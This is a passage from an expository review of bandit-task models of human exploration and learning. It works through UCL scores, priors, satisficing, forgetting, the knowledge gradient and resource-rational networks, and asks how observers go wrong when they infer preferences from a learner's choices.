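Q(A) = 0.6 + 0.5 × 1.75 ≈ 1.47

Q(B) = 0.3 + 1 × 1.75 ≈ 2.05

A learner who always takes the highest score picks B, although their estimate for A is higher. In the stochastic version, the learner applies the softmax rule to the scores and, at a temperature of 0.5, picks B with a probability of about 0.76. Because the noise applies to the whole score, including the bonus, the "errors" in this example are picks of A, the arm with the higher estimate.

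The multiplier is 0.70 on the first round, 1.75 on the sixth and 2.78 on the ninetieth, so the score of an ignored arm rises slowly until the learner tries it again.

The model also handles the horizon poorly, because its formula contains the number of the current round but not the number of rounds left. In the Horizon Task, the first free choice is the fifth pick in both long and short games, so with a fixed K the model predicts the same behaviour in both, but people explore more in the long ones. A modeller can give K or the temperature a different value for each horizon, but then the modeller has built in the effect. The model cannot represent people who avoid uncertain arms, as participants did in the restless task described earlier, because the bonus is always positive with this K.

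### What the theorems guarantee

For the version that always picks the highest score, Reverdy and colleagues proved that regret grows only logarithmically if the prior is uninformative and treats the arms as independent. They later found an oversight in the proof. They had treated the number of times the learner picks an arm as independent of the rewards, but a diner whose first curry is bad will order fewer curries. The repaired proof needs a slightly larger bonus, with 1/(Kt) replaced by 1/(Ktᵃ) for some a above 4/3. The expected number of picks of an inferior arm with gap Δ is then at most

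(6aσᵣ²/Δ²) · log T + terms that grow more slowly

When a is close to 4/3, the leading term is about (8σᵣ²/Δ²) log T, four times the Lai–Robbins lower bound. For a gap of 1 and a thousand rounds, that is 55 picks, compared with a minimum of 14. The correction changes individual scores only modestly. With a = 1.4, the scores in the example rise to 1.63 and 2.36, and B still has the higher score.

The stochastic version has a similar guarantee if the temperature on round t is the smallest gap between any two scores, divided by 2 log t. With two arms, the probability of choosing the lower-scoring one is then 1/(1 + t²), which is 1 in 37 on the sixth round. These probabilities shrink so fast that the noise adds fewer than two expected mistakes per inferior arm, however long the task lasts.

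This cooling rule is psychologically implausible because it makes the noise depend on the closest pair of scores. Reverdy and colleagues call it too strong an assumption about people and use a constant temperature when they model human behaviour. The guarantee does not cover a constant temperature. Even a learner who has fully learned the averages then keeps picking worse arms at a fixed rate, so average regret per round never falls to zero and the model of human behaviour is not consistent, unlike the original algorithm.

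The two other tasks in the family need a learner who changes arms less often. When switching is penalised, the learner uses the UCL score to choose an arm and then repeats it for a block of rounds. The blocks lengthen over time. Rounds 16 to 31, for example, contain three blocks of five and one single pick. Regret still grows like log T, while the number of switches to inferior arms grows only like log log T. On a graph, the learner takes the shortest path to the arm with the highest score and collects the rewards from the arms along the way. Reverdy and colleagues tested neither extension on people, but both matter for inferring preferences from behaviour. The later picks in a block reflect no new decision, and a person may choose an arm on a path only because it is on the way to a better one.

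### When the learner starts with the wrong beliefs

Most people don't start from nothing. Reverdy and colleagues measure the quality of a prior by

ζ = the largest value, over all arms, of |true average − prior mean| / σ₀

A small ζ means the learner's expectations are either accurate or held with little confidence. The paper argues that regret then stays logarithmic with a suitable K, and that an accurate and confident prior can reduce regret further if the score is modified. A large ζ means the learner is confidently wrong, and regret may grow faster than logarithmically.

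Suppose a diner always orders the dish with the highest score, and σᵣ = 1. Soup is worth 5 to them and curry 6, but they expect 5 from the soup and only 3 from the curry. If σ₀ is 1, so that ζ is 3, the bonus for the untried curry grows until the diner orders it on about the thirtieth visit. If σ₀ is 0.2, so that ζ is 15, the curry's score does not overtake the soup's until roughly visit 3 × 10²². This diner will never find out that they prefer curry, and their orders will look exactly like those of someone who prefers soup.

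Overrating a dish does less damage. Suppose the curry is worth only 4 and the diner, just as confident, expects 7. The error is the same size as before, but the diner now orders the curry, is disappointed, and switches to the soup after about forty meals. Srivastava, Reverdy and Leonard (2015), in *Correlated Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, derive an upper bound on mistakes that depends on the direction of the error. The bound includes terms that grow exponentially with the squared error of the prior mean divided by the prior variance, but only when the learner underrates the best arm or overrates an inferior one. Mistakes need not reach this bound, but the soup and curry example shows that underrating the best arm can cause an enormous number of them.

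Beliefs about which arms are alike can mislead in a second way, because with a correlated prior, a reward from one arm also changes the estimates of the others. Suppose a diner expects 5 from both a green and a red curry, with σ₀ = 2 and σᵣ = 1, and believes that their qualities have a correlation of 0.9. A reward of 1 from the green curry lowers its estimate to 1.8. It also lowers the estimate of the untasted red curry to 2.1 and reduces the standard deviation of that belief from 2 to 1.2. This helps the diner avoid a bad meal if the curries are alike, but if the red one is excellent, the diner now has a low estimate of it and a smaller uncertainty bonus to offset that estimate.

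Reverdy and colleagues prove that, for any given sequence of choices, a learner with a correlated prior is at least as certain about every arm as one whose prior has the same variances but no correlations. The theorem is about confidence, not accuracy, and holds whether or not the correlations are real. In the extreme case, a learner who starts with equal expectations for the two curries and treats them as perfectly correlated always gives them the same estimate, so they can never learn that one is better, however many meals they eat.

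### The grid experiment

Reverdy and colleagues recruited 417 people online for a game on a 10 × 10 grid, in which each square was an arm. Each participant had 90 choices, too few to try all 100 squares. The average rewards formed one of two landscapes, both constant along one direction of the grid. Along the other direction, the first landscape had one peak and the second had two peaks of different heights. The overall average was 30 points and the maximum about 60. Each reward was the square's average plus a uniformly random whole number from −5 to 5, whereas the model assumes Gaussian noise. Participants had either 1.5 or 6 seconds per choice, and the game repeated their last choice if they ran out of time.

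Some blocks used other rules that restricted movement. The analysis covers the 326 people who played a standard bandit block, one block each. For each of them the researchers plotted accumulated regret over the 90 choices and found which of three curves fitted best:

- a straight line, a + bt, for 59.2 per cent
- a power curve, atᵇ, for 19.3 per cent
- a logarithmic curve, a + b log t, for 21.5 per cent.

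The last group did well and had significantly less regret than the others. The linear and power groups were indistinguishable until near the end, so the researchers count both as low performers. No group stood out for roughly the first 30 choices.

Simulated UCL learners reproduced the linear and logarithmic curves on the two-peaked landscape. The linear learner had a prior mean of 30, a prior variance of 1,000, no correlation between squares and a temperature of 4. Its prior mean matched the true overall average, but it learned nothing about one square from another and spent most of its 90 choices trying new ones. The logarithmic learner had a prior mean of 200, a prior variance of 10 and a temperature of 1. It assumed a correlation of exp(−d/λ) between squares at distance d, with λ = 4, so adjacent squares correlated at 0.78 and squares five apart at 0.29. Its total regret was less than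 a third of the linear learner's.

By the researchers' own measure, ζ, the successful learner had a much worse prior than the unsuccessful one. It expected 200 points from each square, with a standard deviation of about 3, when the best square gives 60. Its ζ is therefore at least 44, against about 1 for the unsuccessful learner. The prior helps because it is too high. Suppose the first square gives 40 points. With a reward variance of 10, the learner lowers its estimate for that square from 200 to 120, for the neighbouring squares to about 138, and for a square five away to only 177, so it looks next in a distant part of the grid. Every region turns out worse than expected, so the learner surveys the whole grid quickly without visiting every square. ζ is a poor guide here because it doesn't depend on the direction of the error.

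These curves are weak evidence that the model describes people. The researchers chose the two sets of parameters to produce the curves and did not estimate them from anyone's choices. With four adjustable parameters, the model can produce two of the three shapes, but many other learners could too. The shape of a curve also leaves out most of what a person did. Someone who finds a 55-point square at once and never leaves has linear regret, which totals 450 after 90 choices. Someone who spends 30 choices on squares worth 30 points and then finds the best one has a regret of 900, but the curve flattens and looks closer to logarithmic. Predicting which square a person clicks next would be a stronger test of the model.

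### Estimating the model from individual choices

Reverdy and Leonard (2015), in *Parameter estimation in softmax decision-making models with linear objective functions*, fitted the model choice by choice to the same 326 people. They wanted an automated system to learn an experienced operator's intuitions, in the form of a prior, from the operator's behaviour.

Their method is simplest when each option's score is a weighted sum of known quantities x with unknown weights θ. The log-likelihood of the observed choices is then

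ℓ(θ) = Σ [θ·x(chosen option) − log Σⱼ exp(θ·xⱼ)]

where the outer sum runs over choices and the inner one over options. If the quantities vary enough, this function has a single peak, which standard software can find. The UCL score is not a weighted sum, because the prior affects it in a nonlinear way. Reverdy and Leonard therefore start from a guess at the prior, replace the score with a straight-line approximation around that guess, and estimate how far the person departs from it. In this version the temperature falls over time as ν/log t.

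In a simple simulated case with ten options and one unknown parameter, estimates from fewer than 50 choices understated the chooser's noise on average. For a simulated UCL learner with a confident, correlated prior, the method recovered the parameters after about 30 choices. For a learner with a vague prior and no correlations, like the "linear" one above, 100 choices were not enough, and the margins of error for two of the three parameters were many orders of magnitude larger than the parameters. Such a learner picks almost at random while it surveys the options, so those choices contain little information about its beliefs.

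The estimates for people were as follows.

| Group | People | Noise ν | Prior mean | Prior variance | Mean log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low performers, one peak | 153 | 2.78 | 15.5 | 4.54 | −338 |
| Low performers, two peaks | 103 | 3.97 | 21.6 | 5.42 | −331 |
| High performers, one peak | 53 | 25.5 | 25.3 | 332,000 | −273 |
| High performers, two peaks | 17 | 29.5 | 6.08 | 335,000 | −271 |

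These figures nearly reverse the earlier simulations, in which the successful learner had a confident prior and was less noisy than the unsuccessful learner, whose prior was vague. Here, the high performers have extremely vague priors and a larger noise parameter than the low performers, whose priors are confident. Only the correlations agree with the simulations, with λ = 4 for high performers and 0.1 for low performers. Two quite different sets of beliefs can thus produce the same logarithmic curve, so the curve is not enough to identify which set a person holds.

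The new estimates for low performers, nearly four fifths of the sample, have margins of error so wide that they mean little. In the first row, for example, 1/ν is 0.36 with a standard deviation of 90. Reverdy and Leonard conclude that high performers explore more, but the data hardly constrain the low performers' side of that comparison. They also fitted the two groups from different starting guesses, with a prior variance of 10 for low performers and 1,000,000 for high performers. They set λ separately for each group after trying several values on a few people. The approximation is accurate only near the starting guess, but the high performers' estimated prior variance is a third of the guess, and their prior mean falls from 200 to 25 or 6.

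The log-likelihoods give a fairer idea of how well the model predicts. Over 90 choices, a log-likelihood of −338 means that the model typically gave the square the person clicked a probability of 2.3 per cent, and −273 means 4.8 per cent. Guessing at random among 100 squares gives 1 per cent. The model therefore does better than chance, and about twice as well for high performers as for low ones. Reverdy and Leonard suggest that low performers may need a different model. But they don't report comparing theirs with a simple alternative. A rule such as "click the last square again or one beside it" might predict as well, particularly as the game itself repeated the last choice when time ran out. Without that comparison, the fit is weak evidence that people compute anything like an upper credible limit.

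They also found that high performers' parameters differed significantly between the landscapes, and inferred that these people matched their strategy to the task. Selection may explain some of the difference, because the analysis picks out whoever happened to do well on each landscape. Doing well was easier with one peak, where 26 per cent of players reached the high group, than with two, where 14 per cent did. Chance would produce a gap this large only about 2 per cent of the time.

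### Looking for something good enough

The model so far describes a learner who wants the best arm. In the 1950s Herbert Simon proposed that people often look for an option that is good enough, which he called satisficing. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard, 2015) adapts the UCL algorithm to a learner who satisfices.

A satisficing learner has a threshold M and counts an arm as satisfying if its average reward is at least M. On each round, the learner may pick any arm with a score of at least M, including the one they picked last, even if another arm scores higher. If no arm qualifies, they pick the one with the highest score. Regret is the amount by which the chosen arm's average reward falls short of M, so a diner with M = 6 has no regret over a dish worth 7, even if the menu has one worth 9.

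The learner's demand for certainty also matters. A learner who wants to be sure that an arm is satisfying never stops exploring, and the regret still grows like log T. One who accepts a probability δ of being wrong uses a fixed bonus, σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − δ/3), in place of one that grows with time. Such a learner picks an arm that falls short of the threshold by Δ, while the chance of its being unsatisfying still exceeds δ, fewer than

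(4σᵣ²/Δ²) · [Φ⁻¹(1 − δ/3)]² + 1

times, however long the task lasts. With σᵣ = 1, a shortfall of 1 and δ = 0.05, that is at most 19 times. The proofs take the same step that needed repair in the original UCL paper, so the exact bounds may need a similar correction.

A threshold can also apply to each individual reward. Suppose a diner wants every meal to be worth at least 6. A dish with an average of 7 and a standard deviation of 2 meets this threshold 69 per cent of the time, while one with an average of 6.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 meets it 84 per cent of the time. The diner should choose the second, although its average is lower. Reverdy and colleagues show that, with Gaussian rewards, this problem reduces to the previous one if each arm's average m is replaced with (m − M)/σᵣ, where M is the threshold and σᵣ is that arm's standard deviation.

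They offer these as algorithms and do not test them on people, but satisficing gives another way to interpret the grid experiment. A player who settles on a 50-point square and stays there has linear regret by the usual measure, but no satisficing regret if 50 points were enough. The regret curves cannot distinguish such players from those who searched badly. A diner who orders the soup every week may similarly have found it good enough and stopped looking, in which case the orders show that soup passed the threshold but don't show whether the diner would prefer a dish they never tried.

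## Learners with limited memory, planning and effort

A diner who settles for a good-enough dish saves the effort of looking further. People may also save effort on the learning itself, by remembering only recent meals or planning only one meal ahead. The UCL learner, by contrast, gives every past reward its proper weight. Other models drop that assumption, and each predicts a different pattern of choices.

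### One order, several explanations

Suppose a diner has liked the soup four times and then disliked it once, and has never tried the curry. Tonight is their last visit, so they have nothing to gain from exploring. A Bayesian learner with no prior opinion would estimate a 5/7 (0.71) chance of liking the soup and a 1/2 chance of liking the curry, and would order the soup, but this diner orders the curry.

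A person may be a bounded learner, who works under a fixed limit on memory, planning or computation. For example, if they can remember only their last meal, and it was a soup they disliked, they know only that the soup was bad.

A person may be a resource-rational learner, who uses the strategy with the highest reward after subtracting the effort of thinking. If keeping a full tally of past meals would improve dinner by 0.7 points on average but take effort worth 1 point, remembering only the last meal is better.

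A biased learner takes every meal into account but weighs good and bad news differently. A common version of the delta rule has two learning rates:

new Q = Q + α₊(r − Q) if the reward r is above the estimate Q

new Q = Q + α₋(r − Q) if it is below

With α₊ = 0.1 and α₋ = 0.5, four good meals raise the soup's estimated value from 0.5 to 0.67, and the bad one lowers it to 0.34, below the untried curry's 0.5. If the two rates were swapped, the diner would learn more from good meals than from bad ones and would keep ordering the soup until it had been bad seven times in a row, whereas the Bayesian learner would stop after five.

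Finally, the diner may just be noisy. A diner who has the correct estimates but chooses with a softmax temperature of 0.2 orders the curry 26 per cent of the time.

Other meal histories would distinguish these explanations. If the bad meal had come first, the noisy learner would have the same counts and still order the curry 26 per cent of the time, but a diner who remembers only the last meal would stay with the soup. After three bad meals and then a good one, that diner would again stay with the soup, while the biased learner would rate it 0.16 and switch dishes. To tell a resource-rational learner from a bounded one, an experimenter has to change the stakes. A resource-rational diner choosing a dish for a hundred guests would keep a tally, but a diner who cannot remember would not.

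### How people differ

Steyvers, Lee and Wagenmakers (2008), in *A Bayesian analysis of human decision-making on bandit problems*, looked for such differences among 451 people at the University of Amsterdam. Each person played 20 games with four arms and 15 choices, and each choice either gave a reward or did not. The researchers compared four models:

- guessing
- win-stay-lose-shift, followed with probability λ
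- a success-ratio rule, which picks the arm with the highest (s + 1)/(s + f + 2) after s successes and f failures, followed with probability δ
- the optimal strategy, which works backwards from the end of the game, followed with probability w.

The optimal strategy depends on how good a player expects the arms to be. In one example, a player has two choices left among four arms. The first is untried, the second has one success and one failure, the third has two successes in five tries, and the fourth has one failure. A player who thinks good arms are common should try the first arm, and one who thinks they are rare should pick the third. The model therefore lets players differ in optimism, so someone who explores a lot may be playing optimally given a belief that good arms are common.

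Win-stay-lose-shift best described about half the participants. Most of the rest were split about equally between the success-ratio and optimal models, and very few people seemed to guess. These proportions hardly changed under different assumptions about how accurately people carry out a strategy. People whose choices favoured the optimal model scored slightly higher on general intelligence, but the correlation was only 0.13.

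The screen showed each arm's successes and failures throughout the game, so nobody had to remember them. If half the participants really followed win-stay-lose-shift, they ignored information in front of them, which looks more like saving effort than having poor memories.

### Forgetting and the knowledge gradient

Zhang and Yu, in *Forgetful Bayes and myopic planning*, fitted a different set of models to the same games. Their "forgetful" learner believes that an arm's chance of reward may change between rounds. With probability γ it stays the same, and otherwise the arm gets a new chance drawn from the initial distribution. Before each choice, the learner therefore mixes old and initial beliefs:

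belief now = γ × (belief after the last round) + (1 − γ) × (initial belief)

The best-fitting γ was about 0.81, as if people thought each arm changed about every five rounds. If the initial estimate is 0.5 and the learner stops trying an arm rated 0.8, its rating drops to 0.74 after one round and 0.60 after five. This belief was wrong, because the chances were fixed within each game. Zhang and Yu interpret the forgetting as a habit suited to a changing world rather than a failure of memory.

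The choice data alone can't establish that interpretation, because someone whose memories fade at the same rate would make the same choices. Other mechanisms can also produce what looks like forgetting. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026), for example, describes a "pseudo-forgetting" that arises in a model of satisficing.

When the arms really do change, forgetting is useful but hard to do well. *Modeling Human Performance in Restless Bandits with Particle Filters* (Yi, Steyvers and Lee, 2009) studied people in two such tasks, one with sudden hidden changes and one with gradual drift. A particle filter represents a learner's belief as a limited set of guesses about the current state of the arms, and reweights or replaces them as rewards arrive. A simple version accounted for most of the differences between individuals, so a rough approximation to Bayesian learning may be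 enough to describe people in these tasks.

Zhang and Yu combined the forgetful learner with a short-sighted planning rule, the knowledge gradient. According to *On the Identification and Mitigation of Weaknesses in the Knowledge Gradient Policy* (2016), Gupta and Miescke invented it for problems in which only a final decision counts, and Ryzhov and colleagues adapted it to tasks where every choice earns something. The learner pretends that the next choice is their last chance to learn. Write θₖ for the estimate of arm k, and m for the number of choices that will follow this one. The value of learning from arm k is

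vₖ = E[highest estimate after trying k] − highest estimate now

and the learner picks the arm with the highest

θₖ + m · vₖ

Suppose the soup has an estimate of 0.6, based on 6 successes in 10 trials, and the curry is untried, with an estimate of 0.5. A good curry would raise the curry's estimate to 0.67, and a bad one would leave the soup highest at 0.6. These outcomes are equally likely, so the expected highest estimate after trying the curry is 0.633, and v is the increase of 0.033. Eating the soup again would leave it ahead whether it was good or bad, so its v is zero. With m meals still to follow, the curry scores 0.5 + 0.033m and the soup scores 0.6, so the learner tries the curry if m is more than three.

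The rule leaves out the value of trying an option several more times. If the curry's 0.5 came from 5 successes in 10, one more good meal would raise it only to 0.55, which is still below the soup. Its v is then zero, so the learner never tries it again, even with a thousand meals left, although several good curries in a row could change their mind.

Zhang and Yu tested how well the knowledge gradient, epsilon-greedy choice, win-stay-lose-shift and the optimal policy predicted people's choices. They scored each model by the average probability it gave to choices in games left out of the fitting. The knowledge gradient with forgetting scored highest, but its lead over the same rule without forgetting was barely significant (p = 0.048). Forgetting clearly improved epsilon-greedy (p = 0.0001) but did not significantly improve the optimal policy (p = 0.15). When they fitted the models to each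 person separately, epsilon-greedy and the knowledge gradient scored similarly. People resembled epsilon-greedy learners in the early rounds of a game and knowledge-gradient learners later.

The average probability is also a questionable measure, because it rewards overconfidence. If a person picks soup 70 per cent of the time, a model that gives soup a 70 per cent chance scores 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 on average, while a model that predicts soup with certainty scores 0.70. This may have favoured the knowledge gradient, which predicts a single best arm, over epsilon-greedy, which allows for random picks.

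### How much people remember, and how they think arms are related

Giving a model explicit limits and estimating them is a more direct way to study memory and planning. *Bayesian Modeling of Human Sequential Decision-Making on the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* (Acuña and Schrater) modified the Gittins index so that the learner uses only the last few rewards from each arm and looks only a few steps ahead. Five graduate students made 18,098 choices in games with two, three or four arms. After each choice, the game had a 2 per cent chance of ending.

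One competing model was exponential smoothing, which is the delta rule with a constant learning rate. Another was the "hot hand" rule, which leaves an arm after a set number of losses. The table gives each model's negative log-likelihood on held-out choices, where lower is better.

| Model | 2 arms | 3 arms | 4 arms | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing | 1,983 | 4,019 | 6,025 | 12,021 |
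| Limited Gittins index, rewards treated as Gaussian | 1,993 | 3,992 | 5,986 | 12,026 |
| Limited Gittins index, rewards treated as yes or no | 2,382 | 4,794 | 7,194 | 14,293 |
| Hot hand | 3,093 | 6,196 | 9,291 | 18,558 |

The two leading models are practically tied, 5 points apart over 18,098 choices, but they describe quite different people. The limited Gittins learner remembers four rewards from each arm and plans three steps ahead. The smoothing learner doesn't plan, and with its fitted learning rate of 0.1, the last four rewards determine only about a third of an estimate. The estimated memory span also depends on what the learner is assumed to believe about rewards. In the yes-or-no version of the index, the best fit had unlimited memory. These results are evidence against people being hot-hand players, but they don't establish how much people remember or how far ahead they look.

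Acuña and Schrater (2010) argue in *Structure Learning in Human Sequential Decision-Making* that some apparent limitations are a reasonable response to not knowing how the task works. If a cook gets exactly one of two dishes right each night, a soup or a curry, a diner who has a bad soup can tell that the curry was good without ordering it. If the dishes are unrelated, a bad soup gives no information about the curry. A newcomer has to find out whether the dishes are related.

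Sixteen people played 32 two-armed games, half with unrelated arms and half with arms linked in this way, and made 33,904 choices. Nobody told them about the link. The researchers compared a model that infers whether the arms are linked with one that assumes they are, one that assumes they are not, and one that combines delta-rule learning with softmax choice. The model that infers the link predicted people's choices best, although the delta-rule model had five parameters fitted to each person. The inference model also explained most of the choices that would count as too little exploration if the player knew the arms were unrelated.

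It did worse with people who seemed to explore too much. For 9.4 per cent of choices, no model predicted what the person chose, mostly because the person kept picking the worse arm against the evidence. Acuña and Schrater suggest limited memory or a belief that rewards change as explanations. Habit, or learning more from good news than from bad, would have a similar effect.

### The best strategy for a small budget

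Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning*, do not specify a learning rule. They let a computer find the best one of limited complexity. Their learner is a recurrent neural network, a program that carries a set of numbers from one round to the next and updates them after each choice and reward. The researchers train its weights W on simulated bandit tasks to solve

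maximise E[total reward] subject to KL(q(W) ‖ p(W)) ≤ C

The KL term measures how much information it takes to specify the weights, starting from a standard distribution p. The weights stay fixed after training, so within a game the network learns only by updating the numbers it carries from one step to the next.

As the budget C grew, the network moved through a series of familiar strategies. Below 100 nats (a nat is about 1.4 bits of information), it behaved like a noisy softmax learner. Above that, it increasingly resembled Thompson sampling, and from about 1,000 nats it added a small bonus for uncertain arms. On this account, people with different budgets explore differently, each as well as their budget allows.

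Binz and Schulz tested the model on Gershman's data from 44 people, who each played 20 two-armed games of ten choices. The model had a Bayesian information criterion (BIC) of 5,563, against 6,159 for Gershman's hybrid of directed and random exploration, and it was the best model for 32 people. Lower BIC is better, and each fitted parameter adds a penalty. If Binz and Schulz fitted three weights per person for the hybrid and only one budget per person for the model, the penalty would account for about 470 of the 596-point difference, and the model's advantage would be mostly that it is simpler, not that it fits people's choices much better.

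The size of a network's budget also affected its choices. In a gambling task with four arms, patients with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex keep choosing arms that lose 25 points on average over arms that gain 25. Networks with small budgets did so more often than networks with large ones. In the Horizon Task, networks with larger budgets showed more directed exploration but no more random exploration, which is also how people change as they grow up. These parallels are suggestive, but nobody independently measured the budgets of patients or teenagers.

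The budget C also limits how complicated a strategy can be, which is different from limiting the effort of using it on a given night. Because C is fixed, the model does not predict that the diner would think harder when choosing for a hundred guests.

### Learning without values, and models found by machine

So far, every model more sophisticated than win-stay-lose-shift has assumed that people estimate how good each option is. The psychologist Anne Collins doubts that they always do. Sensorimotor AI's *RL Debates 5* (2025) summarises her argument that two other processes can look like value learning. One is working memory, which is quick, holds only a few items and records what led to a good outcome. The other is a slow habit that ignores outcomes. In its simplest form, the strength H of the chosen action grows by

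new H = H + α(1 − H)

whatever the reward. With α = 0.1, ten orders of soup raise its strength from 0 to 0.65, even if every bowl was bad. Working memory steers a person towards good options early on, habit then makes those choices automatic, and the gradual improvement resembles a delta rule.

Collins reanalysed seven data sets with hundreds of participants and found that a combination of working memory and habit, with no value learning, explained them best. Other influences could be separated out in these tasks, so the finding may not carry over to bandit tasks with very random rewards, where a single remembered outcome is a poor guide. If it does, inferring preferences becomes harder, because a habit reflects how often someone chose an option rather than how much they liked it.

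Other researchers use neural networks to find the learning rule behind people's choices. Unlike Binz and Schulz's network, which was trained to earn rewards, these are trained to predict what people do. Such a network could learn the delta rule with softmax choice, so if it predicts better than that rule, this indicates that the delta rule is missing something. In 2025 Ji-An, Benna and Mattar reported that networks with only one to four units often predicted the choices of people and animals better than the standard models. Networks that small can be plotted and inspected, though a person still has to interpret the plots.

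Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) kept the outline of a conventional model but replaced its parts with networks, one at a time, to find out which parts mattered. On a large set of human choices, successful models needed flexible memory variables that keep a detailed record of the past. A single running estimate per option, adjusted up or down after each reward, was not enough. This casts doubt on models that rely on such estimates, including many that analysts use to estimate learning rates, but it doesn't show exactly what people store.

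Symbolic methods aim for a readable equation. One technique offers a program a list of candidate terms and looks for a short combination that reproduces how an estimate changes. For yes-or-no rewards, the biased delta rule becomes

change in Q = α₊r − α₋Q + (α₋ − α₊)rQ

so the rQ term appears only if the person learns differently from good and bad news. The difficulty is that Q is hidden and the program has to infer it from choices. In another approach, from 2025, Castro and colleagues had a language model write and revise small programs. The resulting programs predicted people, rats and flies better than the best existing models of the same task. A short program is easier to read than a network, but it can still be a compact description of behaviour that results from some other process.

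Centaur, also from 2025, goes furthest towards pure prediction. Binz, Schulz and colleagues fine-tuned a large language model on more than ten million choices from 160 psychology experiments, and it predicted new participants' choices better than specialised models in almost all of the experiments. Bowers and colleagues objected that predicting people's choices well doesn't make Centaur a model of how people think. They reported that it could repeat a list of 256 digits, while people manage about seven. Without human memory limits, Centaur can hardly explain how those limits affect learning, but it gives a useful estimate of how much predictable behaviour the simpler models miss.

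### Why the best-fitting model may be the wrong one

Steyvers and colleagues found that half their participants followed win-stay-lose-shift. Zhang and Yu analysed the same people's choices and concluded that forgetful Bayesian learning with a knowledge gradient described them best. The conclusions differ partly because the two studies compared different models. Steyvers and colleagues did not test a forgetful learner, and Zhang and Yu's version of win-stay-lose-shift allowed no mistakes.

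The two descriptions also overlap. If a forgetful learner has a very small γ, then before each choice their beliefs return almost to where they started. A reward leaves their estimate for the last arm slightly above the others, and a failure leaves it slightly below. If they always pick the arm with the highest estimate, they stay after a win and shift after a loss. Some of the people in the win-stay-lose-shift group may have been Bayesian learners who discounted the past very fast.

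Model recovery tests whether an analysis could tell such learners apart. The analyst simulates players who follow each model, fits all the models to the simulated choices, and counts how often the analysis selects the model that generated them. Steyvers and colleagues did this with 451 simulated players per model and correctly identified 98 per cent of the guessers and all of the others. These simulated players followed each strategy without error, which makes them easier to tell apart. Steyvers and colleagues also added errors to the two simple strategies and reported excellent recovery, but they did not report adding errors to the optimal strategy.

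Even a perfect result on a recovery test covers only the models tested. Suppose a diner learns equally from good and bad meals but also forms a habit of repeating past choices. A good soup raises the soup's appeal by 3 through learning and 1 through habit, for a total of 4. A bad soup lowers it by 3 through learning, but habit adds 1, so it falls by only 2. An analyst whose models leave out habit will conclude that the diner learns twice as much from good meals as from bad ones. This conclusion will be wrong even if the test perfectly distinguishes simulated biased learners from unbiased ones, because none of the simulated learners form habits.

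Researchers can also simulate the game with the fitted model and compare its choices with people's. When Zhang and Yu did this, their best model reproduced many trends across a game but did not reproduce how often people stayed with an arm that had just given a reward. Such a mismatch can expose a missing process that comparing model scores would not reveal. A match is weaker evidence, since Collins's simulated learners behave much like value learners without storing any values. To tell the two kinds of learner apart, an experimenter needs a situation in which they would choose differently, such as a choice involving a dish that the diner has often ordered but never enjoyed.

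## Mistaking a learner for someone who already knows

An observer who sees only what a diner orders has to assume something about how the diner chooses. The usual mistake is to assume the diner already knows the menu when they are still learning it. The observer then tends to become far too confident about the diner's preferences, and sometimes ends up further from the truth than if they had ignored the orders.

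### Where the model of the person enters

Write θ for the arms' true average rewards. By Bayes' rule,

P(θ | choices) ∝ P(θ) × P(choices | θ)

The prior, P(θ), is what the observer believed beforehand. The likelihood, P(choices | θ), is how probable these choices would be if θ were true. The observer needs a model of the person to calculate it, so two observers with the same prior who watch the same dinners can reach different conclusions if they model the person differently.

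For a noisily optimal chooser, the observer can simply multiply the probabilities of the separate choices. For a learner, the observer must consider every sequence of unseen rewards the person might have received, work out how probable each one is together with the choices, and add up the results:

P(choices | θ) = Σ Π P(choice t | earlier choices and rewards) × P(reward t | θ, choice t)

where the sum runs over reward sequences and the product over rounds.

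*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives a more general formula for inferring a person's goal and the whole history of their beliefs together. It then assumes that the person knows the true state of the world, so their beliefs need no separate treatment. This assumption makes the calculation much simpler, but it is not safe to make about a learner.

### Five orders, read in two ways

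Suppose a menu has two dishes, A and B, and each pleases the diner with some fixed probability. The observer starts with uniform priors, so every probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible for each dish. The diner orders A, B, B, B, B.

A noisily optimal chooser orders the worse dish 5 per cent of the time. If B is better, the probability of one order of A followed by four of B is 0.05 × 0.95⁴. If A is better, it is 0.95 × 0.05⁴. The ratio is (0.95/0.05)³ = 19³, so starting from even odds, the odds that B is better are 6,859 to 1.

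Now suppose the diner follows win-stay-lose-shift. The orders then imply that A disappointed them once and B pleased them three times. The result of the fifth meal is unknown, because there is no later order to reveal it. If A pleases with probability a and B with probability b, the likelihood is proportional to (1 − a)b³. The posterior density of b is then 4b³, and the chance that a exceeds a given b is (1 − b)², which gives

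P(A is better) = ∫ 4b³(1 − b)² db = 1/15

The odds that B is better are only 14 to 1. Both readings favour B, but the first inflates the odds about 490 times.

The gap widens as the diner keeps ordering B. After one A and ten Bs, the odds are 65 to 1 under the win-stay-lose-shift reading and about 320 billion to 1 under the noisily optimal reading, because there each further order of B multiplies the odds by 19.

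The wrong reading also loses information. A noisily optimal chooser's orders show only which dish is better, not by how much. However many orders the observer sees, their estimates can't rise above 2/3 for the better dish or fall below 1/3 for the other. These limits are the averages of the higher and lower of two uniform random numbers. Under win-stay-lose-shift, the same five orders give estimates of 4/5 for B and 1/3 for A, and further orders would refine both.

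The observer can become overconfident even without assuming a 5 per cent error rate. If they instead treat every error rate from 0 to 50 per cent as equally likely, their odds after five orders are about 8 to 1, which is more cautious than the correct 14 to 1. But after one A and ten Bs, their odds are 314 to 1, while the correct odds are 65 to 1. Uncertainty about the error rate makes the observer more cautious, but they still treat every repeat order as independent evidence from someone who already knows the menu.

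The observer does better to consider both kinds of diner. Win-stay-lose-shift gives the original five orders a probability of 1/16, and noisily optimal choice with 5 per cent errors gives them about 1/49. An observer who thought the two equally likely beforehand should now put about 75 per cent on win-stay-lose-shift, and the combined odds that B is better are 19 to 1. This corrects most of the error, provided that the diner's real rule is one of those the observer considers.

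### Choices made out of curiosity

A win-stay-lose-shift diner switches dishes only after one disappoints them, but curious people may choose things they have no particular reason to like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who watches films from a range of genres before deciding that they enjoy thrillers most.

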